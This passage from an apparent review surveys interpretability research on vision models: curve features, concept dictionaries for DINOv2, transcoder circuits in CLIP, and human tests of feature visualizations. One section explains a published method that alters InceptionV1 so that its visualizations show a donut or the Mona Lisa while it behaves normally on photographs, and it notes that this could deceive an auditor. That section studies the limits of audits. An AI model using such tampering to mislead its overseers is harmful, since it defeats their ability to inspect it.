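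Enough waves can describe any response that varies with angle, so Fel and colleagues also ran a control. They kept the first wave and replaced the rest of the response with an equal amount of random noise. The second and third waves then each accounted for only about 0.04 percent of the variation, hundreds of times less than in the real response.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the large number of curve features comes from the autoencoder, not the network. This is convincing for the additional features in Gorton's dictionary, which may be finer slices of the same set, but less convincing for the ten neurons, because each has its own ReLU and its own weights to the next layer, however it is described. Fel and colleagues' analysis of InceptionV1 was also purely statistical, and they did not move an activation along the continuous set to see whether later neurons responded as if the curve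 had turned.

If they are right about curves, a list of the network's parts should have one entry for curves, with orientation as a variable, rather than one for each angle. Olah and colleagues had already come close to this by describing the weights of the whole curve family with one rotated template. Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) finds such families automatically in mixed3b by training a dictionary on rotated and mirrored images. The curve features it finds match themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also matches itself after half a turn.

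However, the families may not be separate. Fel and colleagues suggest that some curve neurons that respond the same way when the image is rotated 180 degrees use the second wave of the curve block. The method may therefore affect the boundaries between listed parts as much as it affects their number. Not every part would need a variable like orientation. A neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts still has to be split, because no series of intermediate images connects the two as rotation connects two curves.

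## Concept dictionaries and circuits in vision transformers

Most of the work on curves, dogs and cars used InceptionV1, a convolutional network, but many newer vision models, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP, are transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and converts each patch into a vector called a token. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 196 tokens. In the mid-sized models discussed here, each token is a list of 768 numbers. Vision transformers often add a summary token, called CLS, which belongs to no patch and can represent the whole image.

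Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes positive weights over all the tokens, which add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of vectors derived from them. Several heads do this in parallel. The feed-forward step, also called an MLP, processes every token separately. The model adds both results to the token instead of replacing it:

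x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

The running sum x is called the residual stream.

This design makes the weights much harder to interpret. Each weight in InceptionV1 connects neurons in neighboring layers, whereas anything that layer 2 of a transformer adds to the residual stream can still be there at layer 9, so a feature can act directly on features in every later layer. The connection's strength is the dot product of the direction the earlier feature adds and the direction the later feature responds to. A stream with 768 dimensions can't contain thousands of perpendicular directions, so nearly all pairs of features have some connection, including pairs that never occur in the same image. Attention also computes new weights for every image, so the fixed weights alone don't determine which patches influence each other.

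### 32,000 concepts in DINOv2

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of DINOv2, a model trained on unlabeled images. The resulting dictionary has 32,000 concepts, with about eight active per token, and explains more than 88 percent of the variance in DINOv2's activations on 1.4 million ImageNet images.

People often use DINOv2 by training a single linear layer on top of it, which makes it easy to calculate how much each concept matters to a task. If A holds the activations, Z the concept strengths, D the dictionary and W the weights of the added layer, then

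AWᵀ ≈ (ZD)Wᵀ = Z(DWᵀ)

Each entry of DWᵀ is the amount that one unit of a concept adds to one output. Multiplying it by the concept's average strength gives the concept's importance for that output. As with attribution at InceptionV1's mixed5b, this calculation doesn't approximate a nonlinear function, so the only error comes from the dictionary's imperfect reconstruction.

Classification drew on the widest range of concepts. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbits and foxes, one of the three most important concepts fired nearly everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They stop firing when the animal is missing from the picture, so they are not background detectors. To confirm this, the researchers hid random parts of each image, running the model 8,000 times per explanation, and found that the concept depended mainly on the animal.

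A heat map of an Elsewhere concept would therefore mislead a viewer into thinking the network recognizes rabbits by the grass around them. In the early layers of InceptionV1, a neuron gets its input from a small window, so it fires roughly where its pattern is. With attention, a concept can fire away from the object it depends on. The researchers suggest that spreading evidence over the background helps the model when something partly hides the animal, but they did not test this. Their masks show that the concept depends on the animal but don't explain why it doesn't fire on the animal's patches.

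The other tasks used narrower sets of concepts. The 50 most important concepts for segmentation, which divides an image into objects, all fired along outlines. To study depth estimation, the researchers blurred, warped and filtered images and recorded which concepts changed. They found three main groups of concepts, which respond to perspective lines, shadows, and transitions between fine and smooth texture. The last group resembles the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. Many concepts reacted to several kinds of change and did not fit neatly into one group.

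This version of DINOv2 also has four register tokens, which, like CLS, don't correspond to any image patch. Hundreds of concepts fired only on registers, and they tended to represent properties of the whole image, such as its lighting, motion blur or artistic style. Only one concept fired exclusively on CLS, and it did so for every image.

### Two dictionaries from the same data

A list of 32,000 concepts is less useful if a second run of the same method produces a different list. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They paired the directions of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. With a TopK autoencoder on DINOv2, the average was only 0.54. The second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another, where the best match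 had a similarity of 0.58.

The researchers' rough interpretation is that half the concepts reappear in a new run and unrelated ones replace the other half. The average alone doesn't establish this, because it would be the same if every direction had turned by about 57 degrees. Either way, someone who names the concepts from one run can't assume that they would appear in another.

Standard training lets a direction point anywhere, even where the network never produces activations. An archetypal sparse autoencoder instead requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Using every activation would take too much computation, so the method replaces them with 32,000 cluster centers and allows a small deviation:

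D = WC + Λ

The rows of C are the cluster centers. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and Λ is the deviation, whose size the researcher limits. This relaxed version was nearly as accurate as the unconstrained one and much more stable on DINOv2:

| Method, with 2,000 concepts | Variance explained | Stability between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
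| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex matrix factorization | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

A stable dictionary can still be wrong, because a method can produce the same error on every run. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the cluster centers. If different runs share those centers, some of the stability may come from the shared starting points.

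Two further tests measure correctness more directly. The first used a vision transformer trained on ImageNet classes and measured the similarity between each class's weights in the final layer and the closest dictionary direction. With the largest dictionaries, the average was 0.29 for the unconstrained autoencoder and 0.50 for the archetypal one. For the second test, the researchers made collages of four objects and checked whether each object got its own concept. On DINOv2, the unconstrained autoencoder was 81 percent accurate and the archetypal one 94 percent. Each collage contained four of 9 to 20 possible objects, so if all objects were equally common, always answering "absent" would score between 56 and 80 percent. The unconstrained autoencoder scored just above the top of that range, while the archetypal one scored well above it.

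### Directions or regions

The 32,000-concept dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull* uses the archetypal constraint. The paper starts from the usual assumption that an activation is a sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions, but several of its results fit this assumption poorly. Many directions clustered together, and the dictionary as a whole mostly occupied a small number of dimensions. Some directions were almost exact opposites, such as those for white and black shirts. Three concepts fired across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the image.

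The clustering may come from the method rather than from DINOv2. *Archetypal SAE* constrains every direction to be an average of activations. In its smaller dictionaries, this constraint raised coherence, a measure of how closely directions align, from 0.73 to 0.97. It also lowered stable rank, which roughly counts the dimensions that the directions mainly occupy, from 142 to 6. One would expect both changes from such a constraint, and the large dictionary showed similar results.

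The tokens themselves also provide evidence, without a dictionary. Within one image, they lie on a smooth, low-dimensional set, changing gradually inside an object and more sharply at its edges. This smoothness remained after the researchers removed the directions that encode position, although they had suspected that it only reflected the patches' positions.

They propose that a token is a sum of mixtures. Each mixture lies between a few landmarks, which they call archetypes. One mixture might place the token between a rabbit and a fox, and another might place it between brown and white. In symbols,

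x = Σ (α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …), with every α at least zero and the α's within each mixture adding up to 1

The possible values of one mixture form a bounded region with the archetypes at its corners. The proposal is called the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis after the Minkowski sum, which is the set of all sums that take one point from each of several such regions.

In an invented example, the rabbit archetype is (4, 0), the fox (0, 4), brown (1, 1) and white (2, 2). A brown rabbit is (4, 0) + (1, 1) = (5, 1). A brown animal that is three parts rabbit and one part fox is (3, 1) + (1, 1) = (4, 2). If rabbit were a direction instead, adding (4, 0) repeatedly to the brown rabbit would give (9, 1) and then (13, 1), each more rabbit-like than the last. Under the hypothesis, no mixture of archetypes gives those points. This could explain why, when researchers steer a model by adding a direction to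 its activations, the effect often levels off or reverses if they add too much.

Attention lends support to the hypothesis because each head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the model adds the outputs of several heads. However, those vectors come from the tokens of the current image, so the corners of a head's region change with every image. The mathematical result therefore does not establish that all images share fixed landmarks for rabbits or brownness.

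Fel and colleagues also tested the hypothesis on data and describe the results as compatible with it, not as proof. Straight lines between two tokens quickly left the area where real tokens lie, while paths through neighboring tokens stayed close to it. This is weak support, because any curved set would produce the same result. A sum of convex regions is also convex, so a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. The result therefore fits the hypothesis only if tokens use different combinations of regions, which the hypothesis allows, or fill only parts of them.

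In another test, ten archetypes reconstructed an image's tokens more accurately than the sparse autoencoder did. But the researchers fitted the archetypes to each image separately, whereas the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images. The six neuron groups for the puppy and kitten had the same advantage as the archetypes.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, also treat concepts as regions, defining a concept as the set of examples it covers. They prove that one ReLU feature can separate a concept from everything else exactly when the smallest convex region around its examples does not touch the smallest convex region around all the others. Suppose a layer stores size as a single number, with small objects between 0 and 1, medium ones between 2 and 3, and large ones between 4 and 5. No single threshold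 separates the medium objects from the rest, but two features together can, one firing above 1.5 and the other below 3.5. A dictionary may therefore represent an ordinary concept only through a combination of features.

Even if the Minkowski hypothesis is right, researchers can't tell from one layer's activations which regions the model adds. For example, a square with sides of length 2 is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment, each of length 2, but also of two squares with sides of length 1. Fel and colleagues conclude that researchers need attention weights and earlier layers to recover the regions.

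### The cross-layer transcoder

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) also use earlier layers in this way, but they replace the feed-forward steps and leave attention unchanged. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced them for language models. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) used them to extract circuits from CLIP, DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels.

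A transcoder differs from a sparse autoencoder in that it predicts a feed-forward step's output from its input, so it can stand in for the computation. In a CLT, the features of one layer contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones:

zˡ = φ(Wₑˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = W¹→ˡ z¹ + W²→ˡ z² + … + Wˡ→ˡ zˡ

Here xˡ is the input to the feed-forward step in layer l, zˡ holds the feature strengths, and ŷˡ is the predicted output. The function φ sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Training reduces the total squared error Σ‖yˡ − ŷˡ‖² over all layers, plus a penalty for using many features. Chen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries with more active features predicted the outputs better, but their features were less clearly defined. They chose a dictionary size of 6,144 and a sparsity of 35.

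In an earlier study, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a replacement works by training CLTs on two versions of CLIP. The CLTs' predictions usually explained 89 to 95 percent of the variance, averaged over layers. In the version the researchers examined most closely, the fit was nearly perfect in the first and last layers and worst around layers 7 to 9, where the best type of CLT explained about 86 percent.

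These errors add up when a CLT replaces several steps in a row, because each layer then receives a slightly wrong input. CLIP kept its accuracy mainly when Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced only later layers, or only the computation for the CLS token. They found that the output for a patch came mostly from features in its own layer, while the output for CLS drew on many earlier layers. Keeping the contributions of the top four of the twelve layers recovered the original accuracy.

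### A circuit read from the weights

Once a CLT is trained, its weights are fixed, and Chen and colleagues calculate the connection between any two features from them. Feature s adds a direction to the output of each layer between it and a later feature t. The connection is the dot product of the sum of these directions with the direction that t responds to:

w(s→t) = (Σ d_{s,l}) · e_t

As in any residual stream, some of the largest values connect features that never occur together. The researchers therefore multiply each connection by the share of cases in which both features are active:

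ŵ(s→t) = P(s and t both active) × w(s→t)

These are the weights of what they call the global concept circuit. An invented example shows the effect for a school-bus feature:

| Earlier feature | Raw weight | Both active | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coral reef | 6 | 0% | 0 |
| Yellow paint | 2 | 4% | 0.08 |
| Bus windows | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Road | 0.1 | 6% | 0.006 |

The most important feature would be coral reefs if ranked by raw weight and roads if ranked by co-activation. Yellow paint and windows rank highest when the two measures are multiplied.

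The full circuit has too many connections for a person to inspect, so the researchers extract a smaller one for each class. They start with the last-layer features that fire most strongly on images of the class and repeatedly add the features from earlier layers with the strongest connections to those already chosen.

To test the result, they took 50 random ImageNet classes and fixed the ten most important upstream concepts of each at their average values. They repeated this with random concepts and with concepts chosen by only one half of the formula. The table gives the accuracy in each case:

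| Concepts ablated | CLIP | DINO | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by co-activation | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by reweighted weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The reweighted connections identified the most influential concepts in all three models. In CLIP, just ten concepts accounted for nearly two thirds of the accuracy. The result for DINO is less certain, because its accuracy fell by only 14 points, and ablating random concepts raised CLIP's accuracy by 6 points, which suggests how large the noise is. Random concepts are also an easy baseline, since most features are inactive on any given patch. Co-activation is a harder baseline, and the combined formula outperformed it in every model.

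The experiment tests the concepts in the circuit but not the connections between them. Switching off the "wheels" concept may lower accuracy on school buses because the concept contributes to the school-bus feature, as the circuit indicates, or because it affects the answer through another path in the network. A test of the connection would remove only the concept's contribution to that feature and leave its other effects in place. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their global graphs do not fully capture causal relations.

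### Whether the circuit depends on the images

Chen and colleagues describe the global circuit as "input-invariant". The raw weights fit this description because they stay the same whatever image the model receives. The reweighted circuit fits it in a weaker sense. It doesn't depend on any single image, but its co-activation frequencies come from a collection of images, and a different collection would give a different circuit.

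The difference matters for auditing a model. If the collection contained no freight cars with graffiti, the connection from graffiti to freight cars would have a weight of zero, even though the network would be unchanged and graffiti could still affect its answer for a new photograph. An auditor usually wants to find connections like this, which rarely matter in the available data but could matter later.

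The ablation results show that the data contribute a lot to the reweighted circuit. In CLIP, ablating the concepts chosen by raw weight lowered accuracy by 12 points, while ablating those chosen after reweighting lowered it by 38. The raw weights also contribute, since ablating the concepts chosen by co-activation alone lowered accuracy by only 10 points. The reweighted circuit is best understood as a summary of how the model typically behaves on a given set of images.

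Work on language models suggests that some use of data is unavoidable. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) examined a transformer small enough for researchers to measure how individual connections affect its performance. The strongest direct connection from the word fragment "IN" favored "utions" as the next fragment, although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training text. Such interference connections arise because many features share one stream. Useful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so researchers could not have told them apart by weight alone. The model also lacked the normalization steps found in most transformers, which rescale the stream differently for each input. Because of these steps, the raw weights in an ordinary vision transformer only approximate the size of an effect.

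Co-activation is a crude way to filter out interference, because it ignores how strongly the features fire. The interference measure by Costa and Tolooshams includes activation strength, so a rare strong interaction can count for more than a frequent weak one. Suppose one pair of features is active together in 10 percent of cases, with strengths that multiply to 1, and another pair in 2 percent, with strengths that multiply to 25. The average interaction is 0.1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, but a count of co-activations ranks the first pair higher.

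Chen and colleagues also use the two quantities to search for shortcuts. They look for concepts that have a large weight to a class but seldom occur with it in images from three datasets. The search found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which matched earlier research. But a large weight between features that seldom occur together is also typical of interference, which the reweighting was meant to remove. Confirming that a candidate is a shortcut would therefore require an intervention, such as adding graffiti to a picture.

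Researchers can also learn the connections from data instead of reading them from weights. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) trained one dictionary on CLIP's patches and another on its summary of the whole image. They then learned a sparse table of non-negative weights that predicts the image concepts from the patch concepts. They tested the table on a dataset that lists the parts of 11 kinds of object, such as the head, wings and tail of a bird. With the better of two types of autoencoder, the table recovered 89 percent of the listed links, and about 90 percent of the links it proposed were correct. Simple co-occurrence recovered 63 percent of the listed links, and 83 percent of its proposed links were correct, which is further evidence that co-occurrence alone is a poor guide. However, the comparison measures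 agreement with a human list of parts, and a network could recognize birds without combining those parts in that way.

The global circuit's densest connections are in the deep layers for CLIP, in the shallow and middle layers for DINO, and between neighboring layers for the supervised model. Chen and colleagues relate these patterns to each model's strengths, such as DINO's at tasks that need a prediction for every patch. They did not compare CLTs trained from different random seeds, so some of the differences between models could be of the kind that appears between two dictionaries for the same model.

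### The circuit for one photograph

For a single image, Chen and colleagues use attribution instead of the fixed weights. They calculate it as activation times gradient, as in the 2018 article on the puppy and kitten, here between pairs of features. They add up the attributions over all token positions and keep only the features and connections that contribute most to the answer. In CLIP's circuit for a photograph of a school bus, early features for "blue" and "grid" lead to features for wheels and windows, then to features for a working vehicle and a school bus. Summing over positions makes the graph readable but removes information about where in the picture each feature was active.

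To judge such a circuit, the researchers measure its faithfulness and completeness. Let m be the score for the class, G the full graph, C the circuit and ∅ the empty graph. They fix every feature outside the circuit at its average and calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

To measure completeness, they ablate the circuit instead and apply the same formula to what remains, so a lower value is better. Suppose the score is 10 with all features, 2 with none, 8 with only the circuit and 4 with everything except the circuit. Faithfulness is then 6/8 = 0.75 and completeness is 2/8 = 0.25. The circuit alone is enough for most of the score, and the other features can make up for only a little of its loss.

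Across 50 ImageNet classes, the CLT circuits did better on faithfulness and completeness than circuits built from sparse autoencoders with the same dictionary size and sparsity. This held for all three models and every circuit size tested. In CLIP, the average advantage was 24.4 percent for faithfulness and 22.1 percent for completeness. The researchers combined the circuits of all images in a class for this test, so the scores are more informative about a class than about any one photograph.

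Both kinds of circuit leave out most of what attention does. The formula for the global circuit has no term for attention, and Chen and colleagues say that CLTs reflect it only indirectly. This omission is serious for features like DINOv2's Elsewhere concepts, which fire in one part of an image because an animal is in another. Only attention can carry that information between patches, so a circuit of feed-forward features can't explain how these concepts arise.

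The circuits were still useful for changing a model's behavior. The Waterbirds dataset tests whether a classifier recognizes birds or their surroundings, because most of its training pictures show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's output, then extracted circuits from training images with water backgrounds and from those with land backgrounds. Features in both circuits presumably identify birds, so they ablated the features that appeared in only one. The table compares the result with other methods, including SpLiCE, which removes concepts that a person has chosen by name:

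| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random active features | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| CLT circuit | 0.95 | 0.71 |

Accuracy on waterbirds with a land background rose by 23 points, 11 more than with SpLiCE. As a control, removing the same number of other active features, chosen at random, made the classifier much worse on these birds. The method chooses the features automatically, but someone first has to know that the background is the problem and sort the training images by background.

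The rise in the second column and the fall in the first could also have occurred because the intervention simply made the classifier predict "waterbird" more often. Results for landbirds on water would help distinguish the two explanations. If the ablation removed the influence of the background, accuracy on those birds should rise too, whereas a general shift towards "waterbird" would lower it.

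## Tests of whether people can understand the parts

Chen and colleagues could switch off background features in CLIP without anyone knowing what those features meant. Most other work on vision models assumes that people can learn what a neuron or direction does by looking at the pictures for it. This assumption raises three separate questions: whether people can describe the part, whether their description is true, and whether it helps them predict how the network will respond to a new image.

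Tests of whether people agree on a neuron's description, whether it is true, and whether it predicts the neuron's responses can give different results. Suppose a neuron responds to fur, and the nine photographs that activate it most all show dogs. People will agree on the description "dogs". That description is wrong, because the neuron would also respond to a fur rug, but it still predicts the neuron's response to most photographs. A vaguer description, such as "textures", might be true but predict almost nothing.

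### Predicting which image activates a unit

The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), tested whether people could predict which images activate a unit. Participants saw two photographs and had to pick the one that very strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1. The other hardly activated it. To help them, the researchers also showed nine images that activate the unit most and nine that activate it least. These reference images were either feature visualizations, made with the 2017 method, or real photographs.

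Ten participants scored 82 percent with feature visualizations and 92 percent with photographs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also answered faster with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 72 and 91 percent. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Units researchers had picked for clarity were not significantly easier than random ones.

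Photographs may have an advantage in this task because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly supposed to cover natural images. But the main argument for feature visualization was that it can show whether a unit detects fur or dogs, and the task hardly tests this, because someone who mistakes a fur detector for a dog detector will usually still pick the right photograph.

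People can apparently match pictures without being able to say what the pictures have in common, so high accuracy also doesn't mean that they could describe the unit. When the researchers looked at the images for individual units, they were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly.

### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that requires people to know which part of an image activates a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activates the unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy, the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If the unit responds to a dog's head, that should be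 the copy with the head still visible.

The experiment had 323 participants, recruited online. They scored 67 percent with feature visualizations and 60 percent with no reference images. With photographs, partly blurred photographs or a mixture of photographs and visualizations, they scored 66 to 67 percent. Always choosing the copy that shows more of the main object would have scored 63 percent. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored at most 6 percentage points higher than the other participants.

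The task itself caused some of the difficulty. The square had a fixed size, so it could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation. But the task's design made it harder with every kind of reference image, so it doesn't explain why visualizations had no advantage over photographs.

### Larger models and less extreme images

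Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine models using the two-photograph task and found none easier to understand than InceptionV1, the smallest. They were testing whether larger models are easier to understand, as they might be if a network with more neurons stores fewer features in each. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. With photographs as references, participants scored about 80 percent for every model.

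These scores came from the most extreme test images available. Tests of two of the models also used slightly less extreme images, from around the 99th percentile of each unit's activations. Accuracy on these dropped sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with feature visualizations. The pictures are therefore much less useful for recognizing a unit's weaker responses. This is a serious limitation because most of a neuron's activations can be weak, as they were for the curve detector 3b:379.

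Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the comparison between models is flawed because participants can find the right photograph by elimination. If the images that activate a unit least show corn, for example, a test photograph of corn is probably the wrong answer. To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0 percent of the time for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer. In the 2023 study, the scores for these models were 83 and 80 percent, so the transformer scored about 26 points above its new baseline and ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its own.

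Small differences between models in the 2023 study are therefore unreliable. The advantage of photographs over feature visualizations is better supported, because Borowski and colleagues also found it when they showed participants only one strongly activating image, with no weakly activating references to use for elimination. Participants then scored 73 percent with a photograph and 64 percent with a visualization.

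### A feather detector that looks like a donut detector

A picture can also be misleading about the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered InceptionV1 so that its feature visualizations had nothing to do with its behavior on photographs. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They then added a small classifier E, trained to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that occur during feature visualization, from the initial noise to the finished picture. Three more units combine these outputs. In simplified form,

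B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large constant. With k = 100 and made-up activations, the circuit works like this:

| Input | D (donut) | F (feather) | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Image during optimization | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

For photographs, A has the same value as the feather unit, so it can take over that unit's role in the network. During feature visualization, A has the same value as the donut unit, so the optimization produces a donut. The researchers also replaced D with a fixed pattern, which made the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. Altering every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

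Another of their methods needs no classifier. Feature visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added a component to ResNet-50 that stays at zero until the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such circuits, but a company could use them to deceive an outside auditor who relies on feature visualizations. An auditor who also read the weights would have a good chance of noticing, since the weights into A lead back to the donut unit and the added classifier.

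Geirhos and colleagues then tested the unaltered InceptionV1. They made a feature visualization for each output class, ran it through the network, and compared its activations in every layer with those of photographs. On their scale, 1 means that a visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of different classes do. The similarity was close to 0 over the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

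They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. This goes further than the evidence. A visualization lacks the background and lighting of a photograph, so many neurons would respond differently even if it correctly showed what the class unit responds to. A good pencil drawing of a cat might fail the same check. The check also covers only output classes, not neurons such as the curve detectors. Still, one would expect a picture of a cat to activate the same object-part detectors as photographs of cats do, and in many middle layers the visualizations did not.

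### What the proofs require

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that feature visualization can't come with a general guarantee. They treat a unit as a function f that assigns an activation between 0 and 1 to every image. At best, feature visualization finds the images where f is highest and lowest, and the values of f there. They ask what this reveals about f(x) for a new image x.

Suppose a unit's only input is the brightness of one pixel, and its activation is 0 for black and 1 for white. The activation could rise almost to 1 as soon as the pixel is slightly brighter than black, or stay near 0 until the pixel is almost white. The feature visualizations would be the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the unit's activation for a medium gray is nearly 1 or nearly 0. Without more information, the safest prediction is one half, which anyone could make without seeing a visualization.

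The theorems extend this to neural networks in general, and even to functions known to be convex or to increase steadily. For each of these functions, another of the same type has the same extremes but differs so much elsewhere that no method can reliably predict both. A full guarantee requires very strong assumptions, such as that f is constant or is a linear function of a single input. If f can change only slowly from one image to the next, the visualizations can at least show whether a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

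These are worst-case results, so they don't show that feature visualizations are usually misleading, and people in the experiments used them to predict activations better than chance. The theorems also assume that a person has only the two extremes. Olah and colleagues had several other kinds of evidence for the curve detectors besides feature visualization. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining them with other methods such as dataset examples. They add that people can manipulate dataset examples too.

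This is a good defense of the curve detectors, but not of most other neurons in InceptionV1, because researchers had little evidence about those neurons beyond these two methods.

### Pointing to a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-photograph task with two tasks that can't be solved by elimination, and tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. They compared six vision transformers: two trained on class labels and four foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks. For 559 images, they selected the three features that mattered most to the classification.

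For each feature, participants saw a feature visualization, nine strongly activating photographs, and heat maps of where the feature was active. They then either wrote a short description of the feature or clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

The clicks test prediction, and the descriptions test whether people can put the feature into words. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of a feature are. Plausibility measures how similar a description is, according to CLIP, to the most active regions of the nine photographs. Plausibility only partly tests whether a description is true, because it uses the photographs the participants saw. If all nine showed dogs, the description "dogs" would score well even if the feature responded to fur.

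| Model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Trained on labels, base size | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models are base-size, and all scored lower on clicks, plausibility and agreement than the base-size model trained on labels. The choice of features may have contributed, since Colin and colleagues selected them by their importance for classifying ImageNet photographs, which is close to what the label-trained models learned to do.

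People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 came last on clicks and agreement. People's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore weak evidence that they do, which is a problem for the many studies where researchers judged features by looking at them.

The compactness of a model's features was the best predictor of its scores. Features that were active in one small region were easier to locate and describe than features spread over the image. The way clicks were scored doesn't explain this, because random clicks would score less than 50 on compact features. A score of 50 corresponds to the average value of the heat map, and most of a compact heat map lies below its average.

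Colin and colleagues also report that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to establish this. Interpretability correlated negatively with performance on both classification and segmentation, so more capable models may well be harder to understand, though none of the correlations (between −0.48 and −0.77) was statistically significant.

### Scoring descriptions without people

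Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing every unit in InceptionV1 with human participants would cost around $25,000, and dictionaries can be much larger. Researchers have therefore looked for automatic scores that agree with people's judgments. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), for example, proposes an interpretability index and validates it against people's accuracy on the two-photograph task.

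Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a score from research on language models, where a description counts as good if a second model can use it to predict a feature's activity. Their version has five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors that a vision model computes for image patches.
2. Cut each image into a grid of 4 by 4 squares and have a captioning model describe the textures, shapes and colors in each square.
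3. Find the ten images that activate a feature most. Give a language model the captions for five of them, with the feature's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what concept the active squares share.
4. Give the language model this description and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in all 160 squares.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

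In one example using bird photographs, the language model described a feature as responding to green vegetation. It predicted activations of 9, 8 and 4 for three squares where the actual values were 5, 5 and 4, and 0 for several squares where they were 1 or 2. The feature still scored 0.76 because the score is a correlation, which depends on the pattern of the predictions rather than their size.

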